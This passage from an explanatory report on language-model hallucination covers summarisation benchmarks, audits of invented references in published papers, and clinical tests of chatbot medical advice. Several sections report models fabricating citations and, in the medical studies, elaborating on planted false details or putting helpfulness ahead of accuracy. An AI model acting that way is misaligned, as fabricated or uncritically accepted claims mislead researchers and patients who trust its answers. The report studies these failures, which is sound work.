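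Its remedy is FaithJudge, in which a language model is given other summaries of the same article, with errors marked by human annotators, before it judges a new one. In the test on the 75 articles, the model was given the other nine summaries before judging each one. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84 per cent.

FaithJudge missed 74 of the 396 summaries in which the annotators had found contradictory or unsupported information, or 19 per cent. It also flagged 27 of the 203 summaries in which the annotators had found nothing wrong. Tamber and colleagues left the remaining 151 summaries out of the score because the annotators had judged the problems in them benign or questionable. Some of FaithJudge's apparent mistakes may be the annotators' errors, since the annotators did not always agree and the team noticed some wrong labels.

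FaithJudge is useful for a leaderboard that tests every new model on the same articles. It doesn't help with a new document, because nobody has annotated nine other summaries of it.

In Vectara's figures, HHEM flagged only 3.3 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's summaries, so it cannot have raised many false alarms about that model, but it could have missed many more errors. Small differences in rank mean little. When Tamber and colleagues ranked ten models by the errors that people had found, the old leaderboard put 16 of the 45 pairs in the opposite order, and FaithJudge did so for six. The gap between 3.3 and 13.6 per cent is much too wide to be chance with so many articles, but part of it may come from true additions of the kind R1 made. Only human readers could tell how large that part is.

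A low hallucination rate also doesn't guarantee a useful summary. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid hallucination by copying sentences from the article. It could leave out the main finding and still get a perfect score, because the method checks only for unsupported statements.

### Why the rates do not line up

Vectara's old leaderboard gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash a hallucination rate of 1.3 per cent. In BBC research from 2025, which Peters and Chin-Yee cite, Gemini misrepresented the news 34 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for Copilot, 17 per cent for Perplexity and 15 per cent for GPT models. The two Gemini figures may be for different versions, but that could hardly explain a 26-fold difference.

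The tasks are different. In Vectara's test, models had to condense one short passage chosen for them. An assistant that answers a question about the news may have to find the right reports, combine several of them and identify one that is out of date. It can summarise a report faithfully and still mislead the reader because it picked the wrong one. The definition of an error also differs. A journalist may object to a missing qualification or a distorted emphasis, neither of which HHEM measures.

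Even with the same task and the same definition, the error rate depends on whether errors are counted per sentence or per summary. Suppose that one sentence in a hundred contains an error and that errors are independent. A five-sentence summary then has a 4.9 per cent chance of containing at least one error, and a 25-sentence summary has a 22 per cent chance, although their sentences are equally reliable. This may account for some of the rise in the rate on Vectara's new leaderboard, where a summary can be up to a fifth as long as its article, so longer articles allow longer summaries.

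The same arithmetic can make a model that writes little look more accurate than it is. If two models each have an error in 10 per cent of their summaries, but one writes five sentences and the other 25, the first gets about one sentence in 48 wrong and the second about one in 238. This conversion fails when errors cluster, as they tend to in practice, since a model that misidentifies a speaker may get several sentences wrong at once. To compare two published rates, a reader needs to know the length of the summaries, the number of errors in each, and the share with at least one error.

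## Prompting studies and audits: invented references

Invented references are easier to count than most other errors because a cited article either exists or doesn't, whereas people can disagree about whether a summary distorts its source. Some researchers ask a model for references and look each one up to measure how often the model invents them. Others check the reference lists of published papers, where they can find only the invented references that authors, reviewers and editors let through.

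### Asking a model for references

Early studies found that ChatGPT invented many of its references. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) lists six studies in which 51 per cent of ChatGPT's 732 references did not exist. Walters and Wilder then ran their own test, summarised in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote short literature reviews on 42 topics. GPT-3.5 invented 55 per cent of its references and GPT-4 invented 18 per cent.

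Naser asked ten newer models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and collected 69,557. A program looked for each one in three databases and scored the best match from 0 to 100, with up to 60 points for the words of the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser counted any reference scoring below 80 as hallucinated, then repeated the count with a cut-off of 65. The table shows the rates for six of the models.

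| | Cut-off of 80 | Cut-off of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |

Naser's headline figures use the stricter cut-off, but the looser one is more accurate. If a model cites a real article but gives only the first six of the 14 words in its title, the reference scores about 66 even with the right authors and year. Naser had another model search the web for a sample of 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it judged 71 to be real. References in this band make up 58 per cent of those that Naser counted as hallucinated, and treating them as real lowers the overall hallucination rate from 42 to 17 per cent. The score can also be too generous, since a reference with a real title, the right year and entirely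 false authors gets 80 points and passes.

Newer models did not always invent fewer references. GPT-5-mini invented fewer than GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 invented more than its predecessor by either measure.

The rate also varied by subject. With the stricter cut-off, it was 27 per cent for AI research, much of which is free to read online, and 50 per cent for structural engineering, which publishes mainly in subscription journals. All ten models did worse when Naser asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work. The rates were 74 and 55 per cent, both well above the overall 42 per cent, so they must come from only part of the data. The direction of the difference is therefore more dependable than its size.

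*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern within one field. When GPT-4o wrote literature reviews on three mental disorders for the study, 35 of its 176 references (20 per cent) did not exist. The rate was 6 per cent for major depression, but 28 per cent for binge eating disorder and 29 per cent for body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. This fits the evidence that models recall rare subjects less well, since the standard papers on depression appear in many reference lists.

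The evidence on specific requests is weaker. In specialised reviews, 24 per cent of the references were invented, compared with 17 per cent in general ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The difference came entirely from binge eating disorder, where the rates were 46 and 17 per cent. For the other two disorders combined, the rate was slightly lower in specialised reviews, at 14 per cent compared with 17.

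Invented references also tend to change from one attempt to the next. When one of Naser's models gave a reference in only one of three runs, the program found a match 29 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent when the model gave it at least twice. The consistency check on SimpleQA relied on the same tendency of models to repeat answers they recall more often than answers they make up.

Such studies date quickly. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications comparing language models and found that the models were a median of 15.6 months old by the time the results appeared. Most of Naser's models were small or cheap versions even when they were new. A Russian news report by Gubailovsky (2026), *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a more current test, in which Owen Queen of Stanford and a colleague gave the original prompts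 for 50 well-known quirks of language models to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest hardly ever invented references. If that also holds for the obscure subjects on which older models did worst, developers have nearly solved the problem in new models, but the published literature would still contain references that older models invented.

### How an invented reference is put together

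A 2025 conference paper cites "AI for language learning: Conversational agents and personalized feedback" by Wei Xu, Yulia Tsvetkov and Alan Black, giving its location as pages 1 to 15 of volume 10 of the *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2022). *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found no such article. The journal is real, its volume 10 came out in 2022, and the names belong to researchers in the field. The link in the reference leads to a real paper by other people about a language model that works without tokens.

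Next-token prediction can account for this mixture. A journal's name, volume number and year appear together in every reference to that volume, so a model has many chances to learn the combination. It has fewer chances to learn which authors go with which title, because that pairing belongs to a single work. If it can't recall the pairing, it can still produce names that are likely for the topic, then a title that is likely for those names. This explanation is an inference, because we can't tell from the entry alone which tool produced it.

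A working link is poor evidence that a reference is real. GPT-4o gave a DOI (a permanent code that links to a particular article) for 33 of the invented references that Linardon and colleagues found. Twelve of the DOIs didn't work, but the other 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects.

Some hallucinated references give a real title the wrong authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) confirmed 30 hallucinated references in papers on computing education. Thirteen matched no existing work. The other 17 attached false authors to a real title, though seven of those kept at least one correct name. One reference gave the correct conference and DOI for a 2023 paper about AI code generation but credited it to three prominent scholars who had not written it. Readers can still find the paper, so this kind of error does less harm than a wholly invented reference,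 but it gives credit to the wrong people.

Naser thinks that distortion of real works is more common than outright invention, but the audit's scoring cannot really separate the two. Of the references below the stricter cut-off, 31 per cent were "near misses", with scores of 50 to 64, which Naser describes as corrupted versions of real titles. Only 6 per cent resembled nothing in the databases. But an invented reference would be expected to include a real name and a likely date. If these happen to match the author and year of a real work, and three words of the invented ten-word title match too, the reference scores 51 and counts as a near miss.

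### An audit of 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for invented references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before any journal has reviewed them: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The study also included a 10 per cent sample of PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

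They checked whether each cited title existed, in four steps.

1. A program extracted the title and searched for it in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It matched 95.1 per cent of references.
2. GPT-4o-mini removed entries that were probably not academic works, such as web pages. This reduced the unmatched share to 2.33 per cent.
3. The program searched again with cleaner versions of the titles, which left 1.54 per cent.
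4. The researchers looked up the rest in Google Scholar. A title passed if it had a clear match there, or if several papers consistently cited a work of that name.

A reference that fails all four steps may still be real, because it may cite an obscure journal that no database covers or the program may have garbled its title. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate the overall share of invented references, using the years before ChatGPT as a baseline, and do not label any single reference as invented. The share of references with no match was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, and they attribute the rise to invented references. For example, if 1 per cent of references had no match before ChatGPT and 1.4 per cent have none now (these figures are made up), they would estimate that 0.4 per cent of references are now invented.

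The next table gives the size of each collection and the estimated excess in August 2025.

| | Papers | References | Excess rate | Excess references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

They estimate 146,932 invented references in the four collections for the whole of 2025. The number is imprecise because they assumed that the trend up to August continued until December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the monthly count is far too large to have come from the sample alone, so it must be an estimate for the whole archive.

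The invented references mostly appear among genuine ones in papers that otherwise look normal, a pattern that a few reckless authors could not have produced. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10 per cent of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1. The results were similar in PubMed Central. SSRN was worse, with the share of papers missing matches for at least half of their references rising by 2 points.

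Several findings suggest that language models are the main cause. Zhao and colleagues estimated AI use from the wording of arXiv abstracts and found that subfields with more of it had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), as did individual papers. Single authors and small teams had higher rates of unmatched references than large teams. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62 per cent fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. Newcomers may rely more on AI and are less likely to notice an unfamiliar title in their field.

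The names in the unmatched references are also consistent with a model that fills in likely names, which would favour famous ones. They were 22 per cent less likely than names in real references to belong to any known author, but when they did belong to one, that person had published 69 per cent more than the authors in comparable real references.

An excess of 0.39 per cent is far smaller than the rates in the prompting studies, but it does not show that authors check carefully. If a sixth of the references that models supply are invented and nobody removes any, models would have to supply only about 2 per cent of arXiv's references to produce the excess. If they supplied more, authors must have caught some of the inventions or used better tools. The published reference lists do not show which of these explanations is right.

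### Past the moderators and reviewers

ArXiv's moderators screen submissions, but they do not check systematically for invented references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, the excess rate of invented references in these manuscripts had reached 2.2 per cent, several times the rate in accepted papers. Moderation therefore removes some of them as a side effect of rejecting weak papers. But most submissions are accepted, and the researchers estimate that 78.8 per cent of the invented references got through.

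To see how many invented references journals catch, one study compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central. It reports that 85.3 per cent of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. Journals probably do a little better than this implies, because reviewers who spot an invented reference may recommend rejection, and the comparison leaves out papers that were never published. Some of the unmatched references may also have been real, so nobody had a reason to delete them.

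A journal's prestige offers limited protection against invented references. In PubMed Central, the tenth of journals with the highest impact had markedly lower rates, and the bottom tenth had markedly higher ones. Among the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11 to 0.24 per cent with no clear trend.

### The Lancet audit

Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, once used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. Topaz knew that chatbots invent references and checked them all, but the journal's editor queried one that turned out not to exist. In the Chinese interview *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (Lin, 2026), Topaz gave this as the reason for starting an audit of the biomedical literature.

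The audit, *Fabricated citations* by Topaz, Roguin and colleagues, appeared in The Lancet in May 2026. It covers 2.47 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes its method alongside that of Zhao and colleagues. Of 125.6 million references, Topaz's team checked the 97.1 million that came with a DOI or a PubMed number, either of which identifies a single article. A program compared the details in each reference with the article its DOI or PubMed number identified. If they disagreed, the program searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A language model helped filter out harmless discrepancies such as shortened titles, and people checked the results.

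The team found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. The shares of papers in the table come from Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), and the reference counts come from CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*.

| | Papers with at least one invented reference | Invented references per 10,000 papers |
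|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The two columns are easy to confuse. One paper in 277 is about 36 in 10,000, and those 36 contained about 57 invented references, or 1.6 each. Neither column gives the risk that a particular reference is false. The papers had an average of 39 checked references each, so about one checked reference in 6,900 was invented.

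The same distinction matters for review articles, which Topaz singles out because clinical guidelines draw on them. Lin describes the rates of 16.7 per 10,000 for reviews and 10.6 for other papers as numbers of invented references, but they fit the audit's totals only as numbers of affected papers. Reviews also cite more works. If a review had 80 references and an ordinary article had 50, and every reference carried the same small risk, the review would be about 60 per cent more likely to contain an invented reference. Topaz found roughly that difference, so references in reviews may be no less reliable than any others.

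The audit did not establish what caused the invented references. Besides language models, Topaz mentions other possible causes: weak checks at journals, changes in indexing, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell ready-made papers to researchers. Some cases look like organised fraud. In one journal, eleven papers from a single year shared the same two authors, covered unrelated fields and contained 15 invented references between them. In a 2025 surgical paper, 18 of the 30 references the team checked did not exist. A paper mill may also use a language model, so the two explanations overlap.

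The steepest rise came in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Topaz attributes this lag to the 100 to 200 days that a biomedical paper usually takes to get from submission to publication. But Zhao and colleagues found a similar turning point on preprint servers, where papers appear without that delay. They suggest that AI search tools and research assistants, which came later than the first chatbots, led more people to take references from a model. This seems to explain the timing better. Because of the publication delay, though, journals in early 2026 were printing papers written with the models of 2025, so the published rate of invented references could take a while to fall even if the newest models have stopped inventing them.

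### Why the two audits disagree

The papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each. In August 2025, 0.27 per cent of those references were invented, which is nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers. A few months later, Topaz and colleagues found 51 invented references per 10,000 papers in the same archive, one twenty-seventh of that rate.

The references that Topaz's team did not check may account for much of the difference. A work that does not exist has no code, so an invented reference must have another work's code, an invalid code or no code at all. Invented references are therefore most likely to be found among the 28.5 million references without a code, about 11.5 per paper. The two audits would agree if 1.1 per cent of these were invented, which is a plausible rate.

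Topaz's team also set out to confirm individual invented references, and a strict test misses some. Practical Neurology notes that the team estimated the audit's precision, the share of flagged references that really are invented, but not its recall, the share of all invented references that the system flags. Lin's interview puts the system's accuracy at 91 per cent, which suggests that about 3,700 of the 4,046 flagged references were invented, but the number it missed is unknown.

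Zhao and colleagues' method can also overcount invented references. Anything that made real references harder to match after 2022, such as more citations of works the databases had not yet indexed, would add to the excess. The stable three-year baseline makes a large effect of this kind less likely, but unmatched references could still have become more common over the next three years without AI.

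Sakai and colleagues' audit is a rough test for invented references in computational linguistics. They used software to check all 17,842 papers from three conferences in 2024 and 2025, and it flagged 4,104 references with no matching title, in 2,950 papers. The researchers then searched for the flagged works by hand, moving on to the next paper once they had confirmed one invented reference. They confirmed one in only 295 papers, 20 from 2024 (0.3 per cent of that year's papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.6 per cent).

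From these figures, Zhao and colleagues' approach would have estimated about 840 invented references, the excess produced when the flagged share rose from 0.44 per cent of references in 2024 to 0.63 per cent in 2025. The 295 affected papers contained 822 flagged references over both years, and each paper had at least one that was invented. The number of inventions among the flagged references is therefore between 295 and 822, so the estimate has the right order of magnitude but is probably too high, perhaps by a factor of three. If the estimate for PubMed Central were also three times too high, there would still be about 460 invented references per 10,000 papers, nine times as many as Topaz's team found.

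The two fields and the two matching programs differ, so this is only a plausibility check. It suggests that the Lancet figure is well below the true number, while Zhao and colleagues' figure may be somewhat above it. Zhao and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound, partly because they did not count references with real titles but false authors or other errors. Their definition would exclude 17 of the 30 hallucinated references in computing education.

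That smaller audit also supports AI as the cause. Denny and colleagues examined 113,588 references from papers published since 2021, searched by hand for 464 suspicious ones, and confirmed that 30 were invented. These appeared in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. At the field's largest conference, the number of invented references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3 per cent of papers were affected. That percentage is close to Sakai and colleagues' figure for 2025. But the totals are small enough for a single careless author to shift them, since one paper at another conference contained seven of the 30.

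Denny and colleagues also found that a correct reference can easily look false. They examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's record of the cited work. Of these, 229 were correct in the paper itself but wrong in the publisher's copy of the reference list. One author's surname, Chesñevar, had become "Ches nevar". An automatic count that relied on such records without checking them would include many honest authors, and tools that detect invented references have the same problem.

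### Real sources and polluted indexes

None of these audits tests whether a real source supports the sentence that cites it. Suppose a paper states that a nasal spray works in children and cites a genuine trial that included only adults. Every detail of the reference is correct and a title search will find the trial, so only someone who opens the article will find the mistake. Zhao and colleagues believe this kind of error is more common than invented references, which is plausible, but they did not measure it.

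Lawyers also face this problem. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) uses the term "misgrounding" for citing a real case for a ruling the court never made. The case appears in the database under the right name, so looking it up may reassure a reader who does not read the judgment.

Invented references can also come to look real. Google Scholar lists some works found only in other papers' reference lists, so once a paper with an invented reference is online, the invented title can get its own entry. The next author who searches for the title finds the entry, takes it as confirmation that the work exists and copies the reference. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries for works they could not trace have increased steeply since 2024 in all four collections. Sakai and colleagues warn that authors may copy invented references from Google Scholar or reference management software, so an invented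 reference does not prove that the person who cited it used AI.

When Topaz's team ran its audit, 98.4 per cent of the papers with invented references had been neither corrected nor retracted, and HealthDay quotes Topaz as saying that other papers were already citing some of the invented works. Repetition also makes an invention harder to detect. In the last step of Zhao and colleagues' procedure, a title passes if several papers consistently cite it, so an invention that enough authors copy will pass as real.

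## Clinical studies: answers to medical questions

A chatbot's answer to a medical question can reach a patient directly, whereas an invented reference in a medical paper affects patients slowly, if at all, because a review or guideline first has to rely on it. Researchers usually study chatbot answers with written cases, which are cheap and repeatable but leave out the person who asks the question and decides what to do with the answer.

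### Examination scores and open questions

Language models now do very well in medical examinations. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* summarises a Nature Medicine study in which Gemini answered 97.4 per cent of US licensing questions correctly. In open-ended conversations that resembled real consultations, Gemini scored 79.3 per cent, and GPT scored highest, at 88.0 per cent.

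Examination questions are easier than patients' questions in ways that matter for safety. They supply the facts needed for an answer, list the right answer among the options and require only one choice. A patient may forget to mention an important symptom, and a good reply often needs several parts, such as a test, a drug at a particular dose and a warning about when to go to hospital. If a model includes each necessary action 97 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it will leave something out of nearly a third of the plans that need twelve actions.

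*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues, who put 222 patient questions to older models (versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3). Between 5 and 13 per cent of the answers were unsafe, depending on the model.

OpenAI's *HealthBench Professional*, from 2026, uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT at work, including questions about patient care, paperwork and medical research. At least three physicians write and revise the marking scheme for each task. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the product, running GPT-5.4, scored 59.0, while physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7.

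A score of 59 does not mean that 41 per cent of the answers were unsafe. OpenAI deliberately included many tasks that its own models found hard, and about a third of the tasks are attempts to make a model fail. This selection should put the model at a disadvantage, so its lead over the physicians is impressive. But OpenAI built both the test and the product, and a detailed marking scheme favours the most complete answer, which a doctor replying to a colleague may not be trying to write.

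### Harmful advice and harmful omissions

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured the potential for harm more directly. They started with Stanford consultations in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist about a patient. They altered details to protect privacy, kept 100 cases in ten specialties, and made ten variants of each with changes that should not affect the advice.

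For each case, the researchers listed many actions that a doctor might take, both good and bad. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counts as a harmful omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counts as harmful advice. An error is severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating. A language model matched each answer to the list. Its agreement with physicians (a kappa of 0.80) was about as close as the physicians' agreement with each other (0.78).

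One patient with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. In the abbreviated answers that Wu and colleagues print, GPT-5.5's answer was to hold the next dose, contact the oncologist and refer the patient urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was to give drugs to dampen the reaction, then go ahead with the infusion more slowly. This plan was orderly and included close monitoring, so a reader without the relevant training would have little reason to doubt it.

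The main comparison, updated in 2026, covers 20 general and medical models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Depending on the system, 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. More than 80 per cent of these errors were omissions.

A hypothetical doctor who recommended nothing would have made a severe error in 37 per cent of cases. Such a doctor can only make errors of omission, so 37 per cent of cases must have contained at least one action that all three physicians considered critical. If four-fifths of the worst system's severe cases involved an omission, it missed a critical action in about 20 of every 100 cases, which is more than half of the cases that had one. The best system missed one in at most 8 per cent of those cases.

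These rates probably overstate how often a model makes clinically meaningful errors. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a primary care doctor might arrange without being told. Most of the specialists who set the standard also worked in academic hospitals. The comparison between systems is more reliable than the absolute rates because the same grader scored them all.

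The clinical tools made the fewest severe errors. AMBOSS, which sells one of them, says that its product had the 2.9 per cent rate, but Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences among the four. Doximity's *Which AI gives the safest medical advice* reports that the company's own tool beat two recent general models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. In the study that EMARKETER summarises, however, two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate, scored 62.6 and 61.3 per cent in the open-ended conversations, well below all three general models. Different products, questions and marking schemes could each explain the conflict, so a hospital cannot assume that a specialised tool is safer.

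*IatroBench* (2026), which fixed its analysis plan in advance, also found that omissions were the larger problem. It scored six models separately on the two kinds of harm, with higher average scores meaning worse harm. The table shows four of the models.

| | Harm from omissions | Harm from advice given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 |
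| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |

Before the test, the researchers had ranked GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus as the most safety-trained of the six models. These two gave much less harmful advice than Mistral Large, but their omissions were about as harmful. Six models are too few to establish that safety training causes this pattern, and an Opus model did the scoring, which may have favoured Opus.

Both benchmarks complicate the case for abstention. "I don't know" can reasonably score zero on a trivia test, but a medical reply with no false statements can still leave a patient without an urgent referral.

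### Missed emergencies and false alarms

A model can avoid missing emergencies by sending nearly everyone to hospital. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, a 900-case benchmark from the company Cortico, therefore penalises both missed emergencies and unnecessary alarm. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of 20 models, with 73.5 points, but its lead over the next four was too small to be meaningful. Those four included Claude Fable 5.1 (71.1), GPT-6.1 Sol (69.2) and GPT-6 Astra (68.8). Llama 3.1 8B scored −116.6, which is lower than a model would score by sending every patient for urgent care.

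Cortico reports that the six best models missed 1.9 to 2.5 per cent of serious cases and flagged 27 to 29 per cent of harmless ones as serious. The older GPT-5.2 missed about the same share of serious cases but flagged 40 per cent of harmless ones, so newer models raise fewer false alarms without missing more emergencies.

Whether a false-alarm rate of 28 per cent is tolerable depends on how rare emergencies are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people who consult a model are seriously ill. At these rates, the model would miss one of them and send about 266 healthy or mildly ill people for urgent care, more than five for every emergency.

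The answer key is itself a source of error in such tests. Cortico had to replace its earlier labels after they disagreed with the reference standard on 37 of 142 cases.

An independent test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, was less reassuring. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports the researchers' conclusion that the tool may fail to direct people to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases. They also had serious concerns about its safeguards for people at risk of suicide. The two results need not conflict, because a consumer product may use a different model and instructions from those in a benchmark.

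### Planted errors

Patients and doctors also make mistakes in their questions. Omar and colleagues (2025) gave six language models fictional patient cases that each contained one invented term. HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info* describes 300 such queries, including ones about a blood test for "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". Depending on the model, 50 to 82 per cent of the answers elaborated on the invented detail as if it were real.

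The researchers then repeated the test with one added line warning that the information in the case might be inaccurate. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, says in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that the warning cut errors "nearly in half". The models still often treated the invented detail as real.

This resembles PhantomBench, where models explained terms that they would have rejected if asked whether the terms existed. A patient's case gives the model even less reason to check an invented test result, because the result is one detail among many and the user wants help with the patient. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes a study of simple questions about drug safety. Danielle Bitterman, who led the study, argues that general-purpose models tend to put helpfulness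 ahead of critical thinking.

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of robustness tests, classifies the study by Omar and colleagues as not mimicking real use, because it deliberately misrepresents the facts. Doctors rarely order tests that do not exist, but they do mistype names, and patients misremember them. The study is therefore informative about how models treat a false detail, although its rates do not carry over to ordinary questions.

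Not every elaboration is dangerous. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which mentioned something invented, such as a type of brace or a treatment protocol. They found unsupported content in 89.8 per cent of the 500 answers, but only 13.0 per cent contained anything that could change a patient's treatment. Most of the rest had references that the researchers' software could not verify.

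Nearly all the consequential answers must have come from the 45 questions with an invented element, because the coding rules hardly allowed them elsewhere. The rate for those questions was therefore up to 29 per cent. The models differed less in how often they gave consequential answers than in how often they gave unsupported ones. Depending on the model, 73 to 100 per cent of answers contained something unsupported, but only 10 to 16 per cent contained something that could affect treatment. The same questions tended to mislead all five models, so asking a second model would often have provided false reassurance. Allaf and Ozcan themselves decided which errors were serious, and others might judge them differently.

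False advice is harder to detect when it is written in familiar words. For a study in The Lancet Digital Health, researchers inserted one invented recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge summaries. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) gives the example of a patient bleeding from an inflamed gullet, whose altered summary advised drinking cold milk. The researchers tested nine models with more than a million prompts, and Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that the models can repeat false claims that appear in realistic hospital notes or social media discussions. A model that repeats the advice about milk is summarising the note faithfully, but to protect the patient it would have to check whether the advice is sound.

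Warnings also help with more ordinary instructions. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that in a test of 20 models, a brief safety reminder lowered the share of potentially harmful choices from 16.6 to 10.1 per cent. All but one model improved. A hospital can add such a reminder to every prompt at almost no cost, but about three-fifths of the potentially harmful choices would remain.

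### An invented disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, began an experiment with a made-up eye condition. Osmanovic Thunström named it bixonimania and described it in preprints. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*, the supposed symptoms were sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids after using a computer screen.

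The preprints contained plenty of clues that they were fake. *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* quotes Osmanovic Thunström explaining that no eye condition would have "mania" in its name, because that is a psychiatric term. The listed author's affiliation was Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California, and neither the university nor the city exists.

According to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, several popular chatbots might have told a person with sore eyes in 2025 that they had the made-up disease bixonimania. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* adds that the chatbots elaborated on the condition and recommended seeing an ophthalmologist, which is harmless advice for someone with persistent eye trouble.

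A model could have caught the invented blood test, "serum neurostatin," by checking whether the term was familiar, because it had no literature. But bixonimania had papers that falsely described its symptoms and cause, so a model that reproduced them accurately was bound to mislead its user. Krestnikov's small models likewise showed no preference for the truth when every error followed the same rule, and there was hardly any true text about bixonimania to compete with the false.

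A patient who searched for the name would have found the preprints and might have taken them as confirmation. Catching the hoax took some medical knowledge or a willingness to look up the university.

The experiment involved only one disease, so it does not measure how often chatbots repeat false medical claims. The published accounts also do not establish whether each chatbot had learned about bixonimania in training or found it through a web search. Repeating the experiment now would reveal little, because news coverage has changed the text available about bixonimania, and a search now mostly returns articles explaining that it is fake. Chatbots have no such articles to draw on for false claims that journalists have not exposed.

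### A trial with members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) had ordinary people write the questions and judge the answers, which researchers did in all the tests above. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache or symptoms of gallstones. Participants had to choose a level of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that had influenced their choice.

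The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table compares these results with the models' responses to participants.

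| | Right level of care, model alone | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which corresponds to at most about 48 per cent of cases.

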